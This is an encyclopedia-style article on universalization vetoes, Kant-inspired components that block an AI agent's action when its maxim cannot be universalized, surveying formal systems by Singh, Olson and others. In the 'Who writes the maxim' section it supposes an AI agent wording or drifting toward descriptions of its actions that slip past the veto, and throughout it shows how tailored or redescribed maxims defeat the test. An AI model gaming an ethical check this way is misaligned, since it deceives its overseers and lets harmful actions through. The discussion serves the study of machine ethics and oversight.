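# Universalization tests as a veto on AI actions

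## What a universalization veto is and where the idea comes from

A universalization veto is a component of an AI system that checks an action before the system carries it out. It formulates the rule behind the action, works out what would happen if everyone acted on that rule, and blocks the action if the result is incoherent. The idea comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who proposed a test of this kind for human conduct in 1785. Since the 1970s, a few philosophers and computer scientists have tried to put the test into a form a machine could run.

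Suppose an AI agent manages the accounts of a small firm. The firm needs money this week, and a lender will provide it in return for a promise to repay within a month. The agent forecasts that the firm will not repay, but drafts the promise anyway. Before the message is sent, the veto component writes down the rule the agent is about to act on: when short of money, promise to repay a loan without meaning to, in order to get the money. The component then tests what would happen if everyone short of money did the same. Lenders would know that such promises were worthless and would not lend on them. The promise would therefore fail to get the firm the money it was meant to get, so the component blocks the message.

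The agent's plan depends on the lender believing the promise, and in the actual world the lender may well believe it. The objection is that the plan works only as long as other people do not adopt it. This is true even if one more lie would not damage trust in lending, because the imagined world is not a forecast of what will happen if the agent sends the message.

The rule an agent acts on is its *maxim*, usually written as "in circumstances C, do action A for goal G". *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) builds a program around this triple. The goal is needed because the same bodily movement can serve very different plans. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) contrasts a killer who cuts a victim with a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life. *Universalization* means supposing that everyone to whom a maxim applies acts on it, or feels free to, and the *universalized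 world* is the imagined world in which the maxim is everyone's rule. A *veto* is the power to stop an action but not to choose another in its place.

Olson works through a false promise as a formal proof, which shows what the checking step has to do. Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of making her friend Jan a false promise to repay it. The proof needs three non-moral background facts about people and causes: somebody besides Karli also wants travel money, a promise to repay brings in money only if the person who hears it believes it, and people believe such promises only in a world where nobody makes false ones. Suppose Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. At least one other person then does so, so nobody believes promises to repay, and promising no longer brings in money. But Karli also wills to act on her maxim in that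 world, and a rational agent who acts for a goal takes the action to be a means to it. She has therefore willed both that her promise is a means to the money and that it is not. Olson calls the procedure a "negative test", meaning that it looks for a contradiction and forbids the maxim if it finds one.

The argument has no premise that lying is wrong, which is much of its appeal for machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines some capacity for moral reasoning. But the premise about belief is too strong, because taken literally it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust in promises. Olson concedes that the practice of promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add logical terms for "few" and "most".

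### Kant's test and his four examples

Kant set out the test in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Its first principle, the formula of universal law, is to act only on maxims that one could also will to be laws for everybody. "Could will" means that one can suppose, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts on the maxim, not that one would like such a world. The test therefore differs from the Golden Rule, which is based on how one would want others to behave.

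The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* follows the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in treating the formula as a procedure with four steps. Formulate the maxim. Recast it as a law of nature, so that all rational agents must act that way in those circumstances. Ask whether the maxim is even conceivable in a world with that law. If it is, ask whether one could rationally will to act on it there. A maxim that fails on conceivability involves a *contradiction in conception*: its action or its own goal becomes impossible in the universalized world. A maxim that fails on willing involves a *contradiction in the will*: the universalized world is possible, but it defeats something any agent must want. (Kant's readers disagree about what "contradiction" means here, and the choice changes which maxims fail.)

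Kant applied the formula to four cases. Sacramento State's *Kant's four examples of how to apply the categorical imperative* reproduces the passage in an old translation into English.

The first example is a man worn down by misfortune who considers suicide out of self-love, because he expects more suffering than satisfaction if he lives longer. Kant answers that the function of self-love is to further life. If a law of nature made that same feeling lead to the destruction of life, such a nature would contradict itself and so could not exist as a system of nature.

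Kant's next example, the false promise, is the model for the loan story above. A man in need borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he never can. Kant writes that if everyone in difficulty did this, both the promise and the man's purpose in making it would become impossible, since people would laugh at such assurances as empty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the maxim "I will make lying promises when it achieves something I want" is consistent by itself. The contradiction appears only when we combine this maxim with its universalized version, because the liar needs a practice of taking people at their word, which wouldn't exist if everyone made such promises.

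In Kant's example of neglected talents, a comfortably off man prefers pleasure to developing his abilities. Kant grants that a world of idle people could continue to exist, but denies that a rational being can will it, since such a being necessarily wills the development of its faculties. The Stanford entry finds some of this reasoning hardly convincing, because nobody has the time or energy to develop every talent, and if reason did demand it, neglecting one's talents would be irrational without any universalizing. The entry repairs the argument with a different premise, that everyone wills their own happiness, which depends on talents that somebody has developed. A person who enjoys playing the piano, for example, must have learned to play and needs other people who can build pianos.

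The last case is refusal to help. A prosperous man sees others struggling and decides their troubles are not his concern, though he will take nothing from them either. Kant concedes that the human race could survive under such a law, perhaps better than in a world where people praise sympathy and cheat when they can. Yet the man cannot will the law, because he may someday need others' help, and his own law would leave him no hope of getting it.

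Kant treats the suicide and false-promise maxims as contradictions in conception, and the other two as contradictions in the will. The resulting duties differ in strictness. One must never make a lying promise, but one must help others only sometimes and to some extent. This is awkward for a component that inspects one action at a time, because a single refusal to help doesn't violate the duty to help, which forbids a policy of never helping anyone.

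### What the component can and cannot do

Kant's test is suited to be a veto because it can only be applied to an action someone has already thought of. The philosopher Elijah Millgram describes the formula as a test for whether a proposed action is permissible. It doesn't address where the proposal came from or whether a better one was available. Visiting the lender and writing the lender an honest letter would presumably both pass, and the formula doesn't rank them.

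*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a similar division of work for AI agents. It splits an agent into a moral module that determines which types of action are permitted, a decision-making module that chooses the most effective permitted action, and a guard that blocks impermissible actions. A universalization veto would do the work of the moral module and the guard, and the rest of the system would choose the action.

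The formal systems can derive obligations as well as prohibitions. Olson defines an action as obligatory when omitting it for the same purpose is impermissible. Since "never help anyone" fails the test, Olson concludes that Karli must help someone. A pure veto does not use such obligations. It inspects proposed actions, and an agent that does nothing about a stranger in trouble may not have proposed any. To catch such cases, the system would also have to submit its decisions not to act.

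The component has three possible outputs. It *blocks* the action if the test finds an incoherence, *passes* it if the test finds none, and returns *no verdict* if the test yields no usable answer, for instance because the component lacks the background facts or cannot settle on one description of what the agent is doing. A pass means only that the maxim survived this one test, so the action may still be unwise or even harmful.

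Two outputs would be simpler, and Olson's logic has two. It counts a maxim as permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from willing it together with its universal law. Without the premise about when people believe promises, the proof against Karli fails, so her false promise becomes permissible by definition. This does little harm when a philosopher chooses the premises with the case in mind. But in a working agent, a component with no knowledge of lending would let the fraudulent promise go out and record the result in the same way as it would for an honest promise. The separate output is meant to prevent this, whatever the system then does (halting and asking a person are the obvious choices).

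### From Kant to machines

Moshe Kroy published the first attempt at a formal version in 1976, in the journal *Kant-Studien*. It covered part of the formula of universal law and part of Kant's second formula, which forbids treating people merely as means. Kroy used possible-world semantics, which analyses what must or may be true by asking what holds across alternative worlds. Singh notes that Kroy did not implement the formalization. Olson finds a universalizing step in it much like the one in the Karli proof, but thinks Kroy captured something closer to the Golden Rule.

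Three decades later, in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), Thomas Powers of the University of Delaware suggested that a program could use the test to sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by checking their maxims for consistency. He also worried that such a check might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that were obviously contradictory to begin with. The lying promise shows why this worry is serious, since its maxim is consistent until one adds an assumption about how lenders behave. As a remedy, Powers suggested giving the program subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules.

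*Prospects for a Kantian machine* (Powers, 2006), reprinted in a 2011 collection on machine ethics, considers three views of how Kant's test works, each of which requires a different kind of program.

On the view Powers calls mere consistency, the machine makes straightforward deductions from facts to actions. Given the maxim and a list of facts about loans, it checks whether they lead to a contradiction. This version is the easiest to program and the most open to the objection that the test is empty.

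The second view is commonsense practical reasoning, which draws on nonmonotonic logic, where new information can overturn a conclusion that earlier information supported. People often reason this way about promises. A lender normally believes a borrower, but stops after learning that borrowers in this position always default. A program of this kind could include the rule that promises are generally trustworthy without also needing a rule that one lie ends all trust, which is the problem with Olson's premise.

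On the third view, coherency, moral deliberation resembles belief revision, the study of how a body of beliefs should change when a new belief conflicts with it. In the loan example, the machine would try to add the false-promise maxim to its existing commitments and would then have to give something up. This is perhaps the closest of the three views to how a conscientious person thinks, but it makes the verdict depend on what the machine accepted beforehand.

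Powers described these options but did not build them. In 2018 Lindner and Bentzen formalized Kant's second formula and noted that the formula of universal law was in effect still an open problem. The main attempts since then are Singh's 2022 program and Olson's 2026 logic. In both, a maxim fails if its action would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on the maxim. Both also have to be given the maxim. In the loan story, somebody had to turn a draft message and a cash forecast into a rule with circumstances, an action and a goal, and neither system does this. Singh says the program is not yet ready for deployment.

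Proposals continue alongside the prototypes. *Kantian deontology for AI* (Sanwoolu, 2025) responds to the objection that AI systems are not rational agents in Kant's sense by arguing that the maxims governing their actions can still be tested. The objection is less of a problem for a veto than for most machine ethics, because a veto only has to stop certain actions, and an imitation of moral reasoning may be enough for that. *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011) suggests that a machine that only simulated ethical deliberation might be doing as well as a great many humans.

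So far, researchers have built a handful of formal prototypes and run experiments in which they prompt language models to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. There is no public record of a deployed universalization veto.

The closest thing to a universalization veto in a deployed system is written guidance in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its language model Claude to behave. It recommends imagining that 1,000 different users have sent the same message and treating the reply as a policy toward all of them. If the message asks which household chemicals give off a dangerous gas when mixed, most senders are probably curious or careful, and Claude can reasonably tell them what to avoid. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the help. The exercise imagines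 many people asking but only Claude answering, and it decides by weighing harms against benefits. It does not test whether Claude's rule would still achieve its goal if everyone acted on it.

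## Stating the rule behind a proposed action

The test evaluates the rule behind an AI agent's proposed action, but one action can fit many rules. In the loan story, the agent's message to a lender fits "promise falsely when short of money," "write to lenders on weekdays," and "keep business letters short." The component has to choose one rule before it can consider what would happen if others followed it, and that choice often decides the verdict.

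### Three formats for a maxim

Singh's program represents a maxim as a triple of circumstances C, act A and goal G. The circumstances and the goal are statements that are true or false in a possible world. For example, when the borrower sets out, "I am strapped for cash" is true and "I have easy money" is false. The act is a sentence with a blank for a person's name, so the program can later assign the same act to everybody. Singh defines willing a maxim as doing A in every possible world where C holds. A maxim is therefore a standing policy, and any limits on when it applies belong in C.

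Olson writes a maxim in two parts, as For(φ1, φ2), read as "I will do φ1 for φ2". φ1 states that an agent does or omits some action, and φ2 states the purpose. Olson agrees that context matters in moral reasoning but leaves out circumstances because including them invites *tailoring*, which means describing a maxim so narrowly or selectively that it passes the test. Olson leaves the question of how to restore context safely for later work.

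*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) offers a third format, as part of a proposal to combine ethical principles written in logic with facts that a machine learns from observation. It writes an action plan as C(a) ⇒ A(a), which means that agent a regards the reasons C as justifying the action A. The format has no separate goal, so whatever the agent wants appears among the reasons. The reasons should be the most general ones that the agent takes to justify the action.

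| Format | Parts | The false promise in this format | Where a limiting condition goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | Circumstances, act, goal | When short of money, falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money | Into the circumstances |
| Olson | Action, purpose | I will falsely promise to repay a loan in order to have money | Into the wording of the action or purpose |
| Kim and colleagues | Reasons, action | Because I want money and can get it by a false promise, I will promise falsely | Among the reasons |

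Leaving circumstances out of a rule can omit details that matter. Kim and colleagues consider an ambulance that uses its siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would probably stop giving way, and the siren would no longer save any time. An ambulance that uses its siren only in emergencies follows a much better rule, which differs only in its circumstances. Olson's format can still express this rule by including the emergency in the purpose, such as "use the siren in order to get a dying patient to hospital". But this also allows a purpose to include details tailored to pass the test.

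### How the description changes the verdict

Singh's example of tailoring is a rule that permits lying for easy money "when my name is John Doe". Suppose the borrower has that name. If everyone followed the plain rule, "when short of money, lie to get some", his lie would fail, as it did in the loan story. If he adds his name to the rule, universalizing it creates only a few more liars, so lenders keep lending and his lie works. Singh concedes that this maxim passes the test and that it should not.

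The maxim passes in Singh's program because the premise about trust applies only when everybody lies about something. But loan applications carry names, so if everyone knew that people called John Doe lie for money, a lender would turn this one away and the maxim would fail. A tailored detail works best when the person being deceived can't see it, so a careful cheat would choose a condition such as "when I was born between 4.10 and 4.15 in the morning".

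Tailoring can also work by leaving details out. Suppose an heir plans to murder an uncle for his money. Olson's reading of the test rejects murder for money because, in the universalized world, other people would murder the heir for the same money. But the heir could describe the plan as "destroy a collection of cells in order to get money", which is true, since the uncle's body is a collection of cells. People who want money could all act on this rule by chopping onions or scrubbing a kitchen floor, which wouldn't endanger the heir. The component therefore finds no contradiction and allows the killing. Olson's precaution doesn't help, because the maxim contains no circumstances. The loan agent could do the same by calling its false promise "a message that mentions a repayment date".

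A poor description can also get an acceptable action blocked. Singh mentions critics who worry that reproduction would stop if all men followed a maxim that begins "When I am a man, I will marry a man". Kantians often reply that the correct maxim begins "When I love a man", which can be universalized. Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, discusses a toy collector whose maxim is to buy clockwork trains but not sell them. If nobody sold trains, nobody could buy any, so the maxim fails. Millgram accepts that it fails and concludes that the collector needs a more carefully qualified maxim, perhaps one that mentions being a collector.

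The reply about marriage and John Doe's trick both change the circumstances in the maxim until the verdict changes. They differ because people generally do marry for love, while nobody lies because his name is John Doe. A maxim is supposed to state the agent's actual reasons, and you can't tell from its grammar whether it does.

### Why a maxim must be well-formed

Singh's program does screen maxims for a different fault, which is that the circumstances already contain the act or the goal. A maxim without this fault is *well-formed*. A rule to eat breakfast whenever one eats breakfast, for the sake of eating breakfast, is not well-formed. Singh found no discussion of this condition in the philosophical literature. Singh discovered the need for it while programming, because the logic became inconsistent when the axiom representing Kant's formula covered every maxim.

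Singh reports the inconsistency without deriving it, but it seems to come from the definitions. To will the breakfast maxim is to eat breakfast whenever one eats breakfast, which everyone does automatically, even on days when they skip the meal. Singh counts a maxim as effective if its goal comes about exactly when the agent wills the maxim. The agent wills this one in every possible world but has breakfast only in some, so the maxim is not effective. The axiom therefore prohibits it, so a person who is eating breakfast has an obligation not to be eating breakfast. Nobody can satisfy that obligation, so the axiom contradicts the underlying logic, which includes the principle that "ought" implies "can".

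Singh's formula for the condition is stronger than the accompanying explanation. It requires ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A) at every possible world. An ordinary "if C then A" is false only where C holds and A does not, so the formula, taken literally, requires that in every world the circumstances hold and the agent neither acts nor reaches the goal. Requiring only one such world would be enough to exclude the breakfast maxim.

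Well-formedness offers no protection against tailoring. Being called John Doe does not entail lying or having money, so John Doe's maxim is perfectly well-formed.

### The murderer at the door

The best-known dispute over how to describe an action concerns Kant's 1797 essay "On a Supposed Right to Lie from Love of Humanity". A murderer asks whether your friend, whom he means to kill, is in your house. As Timmermann (2025) summarizes the thesis in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, you must answer truthfully, even when only a bold lie might save your friend. Interpreters have called the essay "grotesque" and "morally perverse". A veto component that followed it would block the lie, which would be a clear false veto.

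Korsgaard (1986) argued in *The Right to Lie* that the formula of universal law, applied carefully, permits this lie. A murderer who gets his information by asking questions has to hide his purpose, and he supposes that you don't know who he is. Even if he knows that everyone lies to murderers, he has no reason to expect a lie from you. The lie would therefore still work if everyone in your position told it, even if you announced the policy in advance. If murderers usually announced what they wanted, a universal practice of lying to them might defeat itself, since they would expect the lie and ignore it. On this account the maxim is to lie to a deceiver, and it passes the test.

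Korsgaard holds that Kant's other formulas, including the one against treating people merely as means, still forbid the lie. Her argument also does not cover a murderer who states his intentions openly. Singh notes that Korsgaard recommends refusing to answer him. If he then searches the house, your friend is no better off than if you had told the truth. Your friend is in equal danger whether or not the murderer hides his intentions, so it is odd that the verdict should depend on whether he does.

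Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, replied that Korsgaard's argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "circumstances". If the maxim is "lie when you are addressing a murderer", then in the universalized world the murderer knows that everyone who addresses a murderer lies. Since he also knows that he is a murderer, he concludes that you will lie, so the lie fails and the maxim fails the test. Korsgaard's argument needs a different maxim, "lie when you *believe* you are addressing a murderer". This maxim passes because the murderer thinks you don't believe he is one.

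Pruss argues that maxims normally take the factual form, without "believe". One of his reasons is the case of a drug that cures an unpleasant disease but kills patients who have a rarer one, which even good doctors easily mistake for the first. "Prescribe the drug to patients you know to have the first disease, to make people happier" is a good rule. It becomes a bad rule if "you know" is changed to "you *think* you know", because if every doctor followed it, the deaths would outweigh the relief. So the belief version permits the lie and forbids the prescription, while the factual version does the reverse.

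Pruss acknowledges that the factual version has an awkward consequence. In its universalized world, people lie to all murderers, including those they have no idea are murderers. Pruss answers that a universal law here means a law of nature, so the people in that world need not be acting on a maxim at all. This is a lot to accept for the sake of one word, and the factual version also fits software poorly. An agent that gives false information to suspected fraudsters acts when its estimate of fraud is high enough, and its estimates are sometimes wrong. It therefore follows the belief version, even if its designers intended the factual one.

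Singh's program includes a proof that the lie to the murderer is permissible. The surrounding discussion sets out three assumptions taken from Korsgaard: the murderer will believe you, people don't believe a statement they think is a lie, and if a maxim is universal, people expect others to act on it. The last assumption is more specific in its formal version, where one person expects another to perform the act if the first believes that the second *believes* the circumstances hold. This is the belief version of the maxim, so Singh assumes Korsgaard's position on the point that Pruss disputes.

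None of this affects the result, because the proof uses none of the three common-sense assumptions. Its only premises are that the murderer's own maxim is well-formed and that there is a murderer at the door. According to a comment in the code, the common-sense assumptions are too weak to produce a prohibition and are "thus unused in this proof". The program therefore reaches Korsgaard's verdict without using her argument. If a veto component relied on such a proof, its user could not learn from the proof why the lie is acceptable, or whether it would still be acceptable if the murderer announced himself.

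### Remedies for tailoring

Kim and colleagues require an agent to state its most general reasons, which deals well with the John Doe case. A thief who would take any item in the shop cannot write "watch" into the plan, and a liar who would lie under any name cannot write "John Doe". One can test this with a software agent by changing the name on the account and running the agent again. If it drafts the same message, the name was not one of its reasons.

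The requirement is less effective against the heir, since "destroy a collection of cells" is already more general than "murder". A better check is whether the action, as described, is a means to the goal. Killing this uncle brings the heir an inheritance, but destroying cells generally does not. Full honesty can also make a maxim narrower. Kim and colleagues admit in a note that a real thief might have further reasons, such as a belief that the shop can bear the loss and that no employee will suffer for it. If the thief would not steal without those beliefs, they belong in the maxim, which then covers fewer thefts and is more likely to pass the test.

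*Formulating Maxims* recommends a simpler approach, which is to leave specifics such as names, dates and times out of maxims. This would remove the name John Doe. But Pruss imagines someone who wants to kill a noisy neighbour and adopts a maxim of murdering every man who plays the piano loudly at night in a south-facing third-floor flat, is trained as an accountant, and has the neighbour's exact height and weight. This maxim contains no name but may still pick out one man. A filter could also ban measurements, but it would then remove the dose from a prescription.

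Pruss's own answer is that no sane person could act on such a maxim, because the neighbour's height has nothing to do with the reasons for killing him. This is plausible for people but less reassuring for software, since a programmer can make a program act on any trigger. Even among people, irrelevant detail is only part of the problem. Forschler's *From Supervenience to “Universal Law”* describes someone who rolls six dice every morning and, if all six come up six, kills one person that day, provided there is some advantage in it. Six sixes come up on average once in 46,656 rolls, so if everyone followed this rule, each person would face a chance of at most about 0.8% a year of being killed by it. Most people in that frightening world could still carry out their plans, including the occasional advantageous killing, so the maxim passes even if it describes the killer's reasons completely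 accurately.

The philosopher Barbara Herman's answer is to train the person who writes the maxim. In Sanwoolu's (2025) summary, people learn *rules of moral salience* through their upbringing. They use these rules to pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention and belong in the maxim, but not to decide whether an action is right. The heir's description would fail immediately, because anyone with a normal upbringing notices that the cells are a person. But the component now needs moral knowledge before the test begins, and whoever supplies the list of salient features settles many of the verdicts in advance.

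Such a list would also need to be long. In an example Sanwoolu cites from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment, unless the person was wrongly convicted. An agent can use Kant's formula to test a maxim at any of these three stages, but nothing in the formula directs the agent to the next one. Herman bases the rules of salience on the moral law, but Sanwoolu finds little support for this in Kant's texts and turns instead to practical judgment, the ability to connect general rules with particular cases. If you promised Toby $5,000 under duress, for example, you would begin with "always keep promises", notice the duress, revise the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress, and then test the revised maxim.

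Millgram thinks that after repeated revision a maxim has so many exceptions that it resembles the tax code, and people can no longer work out what the universalized world would look like, or even what the maxim requires. A computer can keep track of more clauses than a person, but it would also need background facts for every clause. Some revisions also fail the test they were meant to pass. Millgram once needed to leave a rental car for a few minutes in a permit-only car park in Milan while he carried bags upstairs. One car with its hazard lights on would have done little harm, but if the rules allowed this for everyone who needed it, drivers would plan around it and the car park would always be full.

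*Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered* (2024) offers the more modest condition that a permissible maxim must contain only morally relevant properties, but need not contain all of them. This excludes John Doe's name and the neighbour's weight, provided somebody can say which properties are relevant. But letting a maxim omit relevant properties is dangerous when the test is used as a veto. A drone could describe its plan as bombing a weapons factory to shorten a war and meet the condition, even though the description leaves out the hospital next door.

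Another way to exclude bad descriptions is to deny that they are maxims. Onora O'Neill distinguishes the specific intention behind an act from the *underlying intention* that the act serves, and applies Kant's test only to the latter. The intention underlying "lie when my name is John Doe" is presumably something like "deceive people when it benefits me", which fails the test. The intention underlying "destroy a collection of cells" is "kill for money". If the component could reliably find the underlying intention, it would reject both.

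It is hard to decide how far back to trace the intentions behind an action. Millgram gives the example of a driver who tops up the tank to avoid running out of petrol, avoids running out to keep the car reliable, and keeps the car reliable to get to places on time. Each intention underlies the one before it, and Forschler objects that none of them is "underlying" in itself. Somebody could also hold a dreadful rule as a basic commitment, with no further intention behind it. Millgram adds that without a firm boundary between maxims and more specific intentions, agents can decide for themselves when the test applies. A liar could say that this particular lie is too specific to count as a maxim, and the strict prohibition would then be left to the liar's discretion.

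The philosopher Sven Nyholm has used a similar defence, setting aside alleged counterexamples because they are not maxims in Kant's sense. *Maxims and the Role of Moral Principles* replies that this makes it unclear why the remaining maxims need a universalization procedure, since some of them are clearly permissible anyway. If a veto component rejects an action's description because it is not a maxim, that is at most a reason to return no verdict. Letting the action through on that basis would be a serious mistake.

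*How to Make Ethical Universalization Tests Work* (Forschler 2007) instead tests maxims in sets. Choosing a maxim commits the agent to more general, higher-order maxims about adopting rules of that kind, and these must pass too. John Doe picked a trait he happens to have and adopted a rule that lets people with that trait lie. His higher-order maxim is something like "when a lie would benefit me, adopt a rule that lets people with some trait of mine tell it". The narrow rule passes, but the higher-order maxim fails because everyone has some trait they could use this way. If everyone acted on it, self-serving lies would be so common that nobody would believe them.

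The same step blocks the heir, whose higher-order maxim is to redescribe any forbidden act until it sounds harmless. If everyone did that, the heir would be in as much danger as the uncle. The step still permits honest narrow rules. A surgeon who follows rules that apply only to surgeons is acting on the higher-order maxim of following the rules of one's job, which everyone can do. Of the remedies here, this one handles tailoring best, but it doesn't solve every case. In his later article, Forschler still counts the six-dice maxim as passing Kant's test. Somebody also has to state the higher-order maxim, and anyone able to disguise the original rule could disguise this one too.

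### Who writes the maxim

Pruss remarks that people cannot choose their maxims at will. If so, a maxim is a fact about the agent, and a statement of it can be false. The agent may not be a reliable source for its own maxim, because it has a task to finish and the component that runs the test can block it. An agent with a good model of that component could word its maxim to get past it. An agent could also give a misleading description without meaning to. If developers train it on how often it completes its tasks, and some descriptions pass the check more often than others, it may come to favour those descriptions without representing them as misleading.

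Kim and colleagues avoid self-description by requiring that the part of an AI system that makes ethically relevant decisions follow explicit if-then rules. The maxim is then the rule that the system executes, and a checker can read it directly from the code. In their ambulance example, the agent whose reasons count is the designer of the vehicle's software. This approach is attractive where it applies, but it excludes agents built on neural networks, whose decisions follow no written rule. They note that one can extract rules that approximate such a system's behaviour, but the veto would then apply to those approximate rules.

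Singh proposes a separate *input parser* that turns a situation into a maxim before the test begins. For a drone about to attack a weapons factory in wartime, the parser should produce a maxim of bombing a factory beside a hospital to end the war early. This requires deciding which details belong in the maxim, such as the hospital, and which don't, such as the factory's colour. Singh calls this an open problem and suggests heuristics for "moral closeness", or machine learning. A separate parser has no goal that the bombing would advance, but it still depends on what the agent reports about its situation.

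Sanwoolu argues that language models could do this work. Nearly all of them are *transformers*, networks that weigh every part of a text against every other part. This mechanism, called self-attention, lets a model tell "lies" in "speak no lies" from "lies" in "he lies down". Sanwoolu compares it with practical judgment, which also places a particular case under the right general heading, and concludes that transformers have a functional equivalent of practical judgment and could learn to form maxims by observing how a Kantian agent behaves. The comparison shows that models are sensitive to context, but it gives little reason to think that a model that can sort out the senses of a word would also notice the hospital.

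Sanwoolu also tested this in a 2024 conversation with Google's Gemini. Sanwoolu told Gemini that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked what Harry's maxim was and whether it could be universalized. Gemini answered that the maxim was to use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy and resources, and that this could not be universalized. When asked for other possible maxims, Gemini gave three. Using whatever appliances are available, regardless of efficiency, "likely fails". Using the oven because one cannot afford a better one might pass or fail, depending on how it is framed. Using it just this once, while working towards something more sustainable, is "more likely to pass".

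Sanwoolu takes the mention of poverty as a sign that the model can respond to morally relevant facts, but he calls this a simulation driven by statistical patterns. He also observes that Gemini objected to the first alternative because of its consequences, whereas a Kantian would have looked for a contradiction in Harry's will. The more basic problem for a veto component is that Gemini made up the reasons that softened the verdict, since the prompt said nothing about Harry's income or his plans for the future. Current models are far more capable and would probably write more convincing maxims, but they still couldn't recover Harry's reasons from a sentence that doesn't contain them. The component needs evidence from outside the description, such as the agent's instructions, the plan it was following, and what it does when somebody changes the details.

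## Imagining everyone acting on the rule

Once the component has a maxim, it has to work out what the world would be like if everyone acted on it. It first needs a way to generalize the maxim, because Karli's concerns one traveller and one friend, and Kant did not mean her to imagine the whole population making false promises to Jan.

### Replacing names with "all" and "some"

Olson generalizes a maxim by replacing the names in it with variables. Karli's maxim, in Olson's format of an action followed by a purpose, is:

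For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The conversion has four steps:

1. List the agent and everyone and everything that the purpose names. Here the list contains only Karli.
2. List whatever the action names that is not already on the first list. Here that is Jan.
3. Swap each name for a variable of the same type. Karli becomes a₁ and Jan becomes a₂, and both variables stand for agents.
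4. Put "for all" in front of the variables from the first list and "there is some" in front of those from the second, and state that whoever wills the purpose does the action.

The result is a universal law:

∀a₁ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))]

In words, everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The "somebody" can be a different person for each liar.

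Olson's murder example shows why the law replaces names in the purpose with "all". Karli and Jan are competing for a job, and Karli plans to murder Jan in order to be hired over her and hold the job securely. The law applies to all people and all jobs, so whoever wants to be hired over a rival and hold the job securely murders that rival. Somebody else presumably wants to be hired over Karli and therefore murders her, so murdering Jan no longer gets Karli a secure job.

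Suppose Karli had the same plan and the same victim, but described her purpose only as holding the job securely. Jan's name would then appear only in the action, and the law would be that everyone who wants a secure job murders somebody. That would be a terrible world, but it doesn't follow that anyone murders Karli, so Olson's proof would need another premise.

The rule works better for helping. "Never help anyone, in order to have leisure" becomes a law under which nobody who wants leisure helps anyone, and Olson derives a contradiction from it. "Don't help Jan, in order to have leisure" becomes a law under which everyone who wants leisure fails to help at least one person. That is already true of almost everyone, so the single refusal passes the test, as it should if the duty to help leaves people some choice.

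The rule replaces only names, so much depends on what the programmer writes as a name. Suppose the programmer represents the false promise as say(jan, s₁), where s₁ is the name of the sentence "I will repay you". Unless the program also records s₁ as a type of false promise, the law becomes "everyone who wants travel money says something to somebody". Everyone could follow that law without a problem, so the component permits the false promise. Olson acknowledges that philosophers have found this step hard to automate and offers the rule as a "working solution".

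### Doing it and feeling free to do it

In Olson's universal law, everyone who has the purpose performs the action. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020), a psychological study, points out that asking "what if everybody did that?" in this way has absurd results. For example, it would be wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone did. Olson's rule seems to have this problem. If the maxim is "fill people's teeth in order to earn a living", nearly every adult would become a dentist, including the farmers, and the dentists would soon run out of paying patients.

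Levine and colleagues propose a different question: what if everyone *felt free* to do that? People presumably feel free to become dentists already, and most of them aren't interested. The choice is therefore harmless. This version changes only what people think they may do and then works out their behaviour from what they want. It needs an extra background fact, which is how many people would do the thing if they felt free to. (Levine and colleagues call these people *interested parties* and base a model of moral judgment on their number.)

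Kant's wording supports both versions. Under his formula, the agent must treat the maxim as a law of nature, which suggests that everyone acts on it. But *Kant Can’t Get No . . . Contradiction* (Sesardić, 2020) quotes two passages that describe a permission. In one, the law is that everyone in need "could promise whatever he pleases". In the other, Kant asks whether everyone "may make a false promise" when in difficulty.

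Whether we imagine everyone acting on a rule or everyone feeling free to act on it matters little for false promises, because plenty of people short of money would lie if they felt free to. It matters more for wrongs that few people want to commit, such as opening strangers' letters out of curiosity. If everyone did this, people would stop putting anything interesting in letters. But if everyone merely felt free to do it, most would not bother, and the snoop's plan would still work. A test that vetoes only plans that would defeat their own goals would then allow it. So asking what people feel free to do prevents false vetoes like the one on dentistry but can add missed vetoes. The two questions differ less if "everyone" means copies of one AI model, since copies tend to act alike.

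### Everyone at once, or anyone anywhere

Both versions involve the whole population of a single imagined world. A moral judgment can also be universal in another sense. If Karli judges that her circumstances and goal justify a false promise, she must make the same judgment about any other person with the same circumstances and goal, in any possible world, regardless of what everyone else there is doing. Philosophers call this *moral supervenience*: two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other respect.

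Forschler uses a little notation to separate the two ideas. Let W mean "I will that", and let Mx mean "x follows the maxim M". Then:

- W∀x Mx says that I will a world in which everyone follows the maxim.
- ∀x W Mx says that, for each possible agent in each possible world, I will that this agent follow the maxim.

It is easy to slip from a claim about each agent considered separately to a claim about all of them acting together. *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) does this. It starts from the premise that if I take certain reasons to justify my action, I must take them to justify the same action for anyone to whom they apply. It concludes that I must be able to rationally believe that my reasons are consistent with everyone who has them taking the same action.

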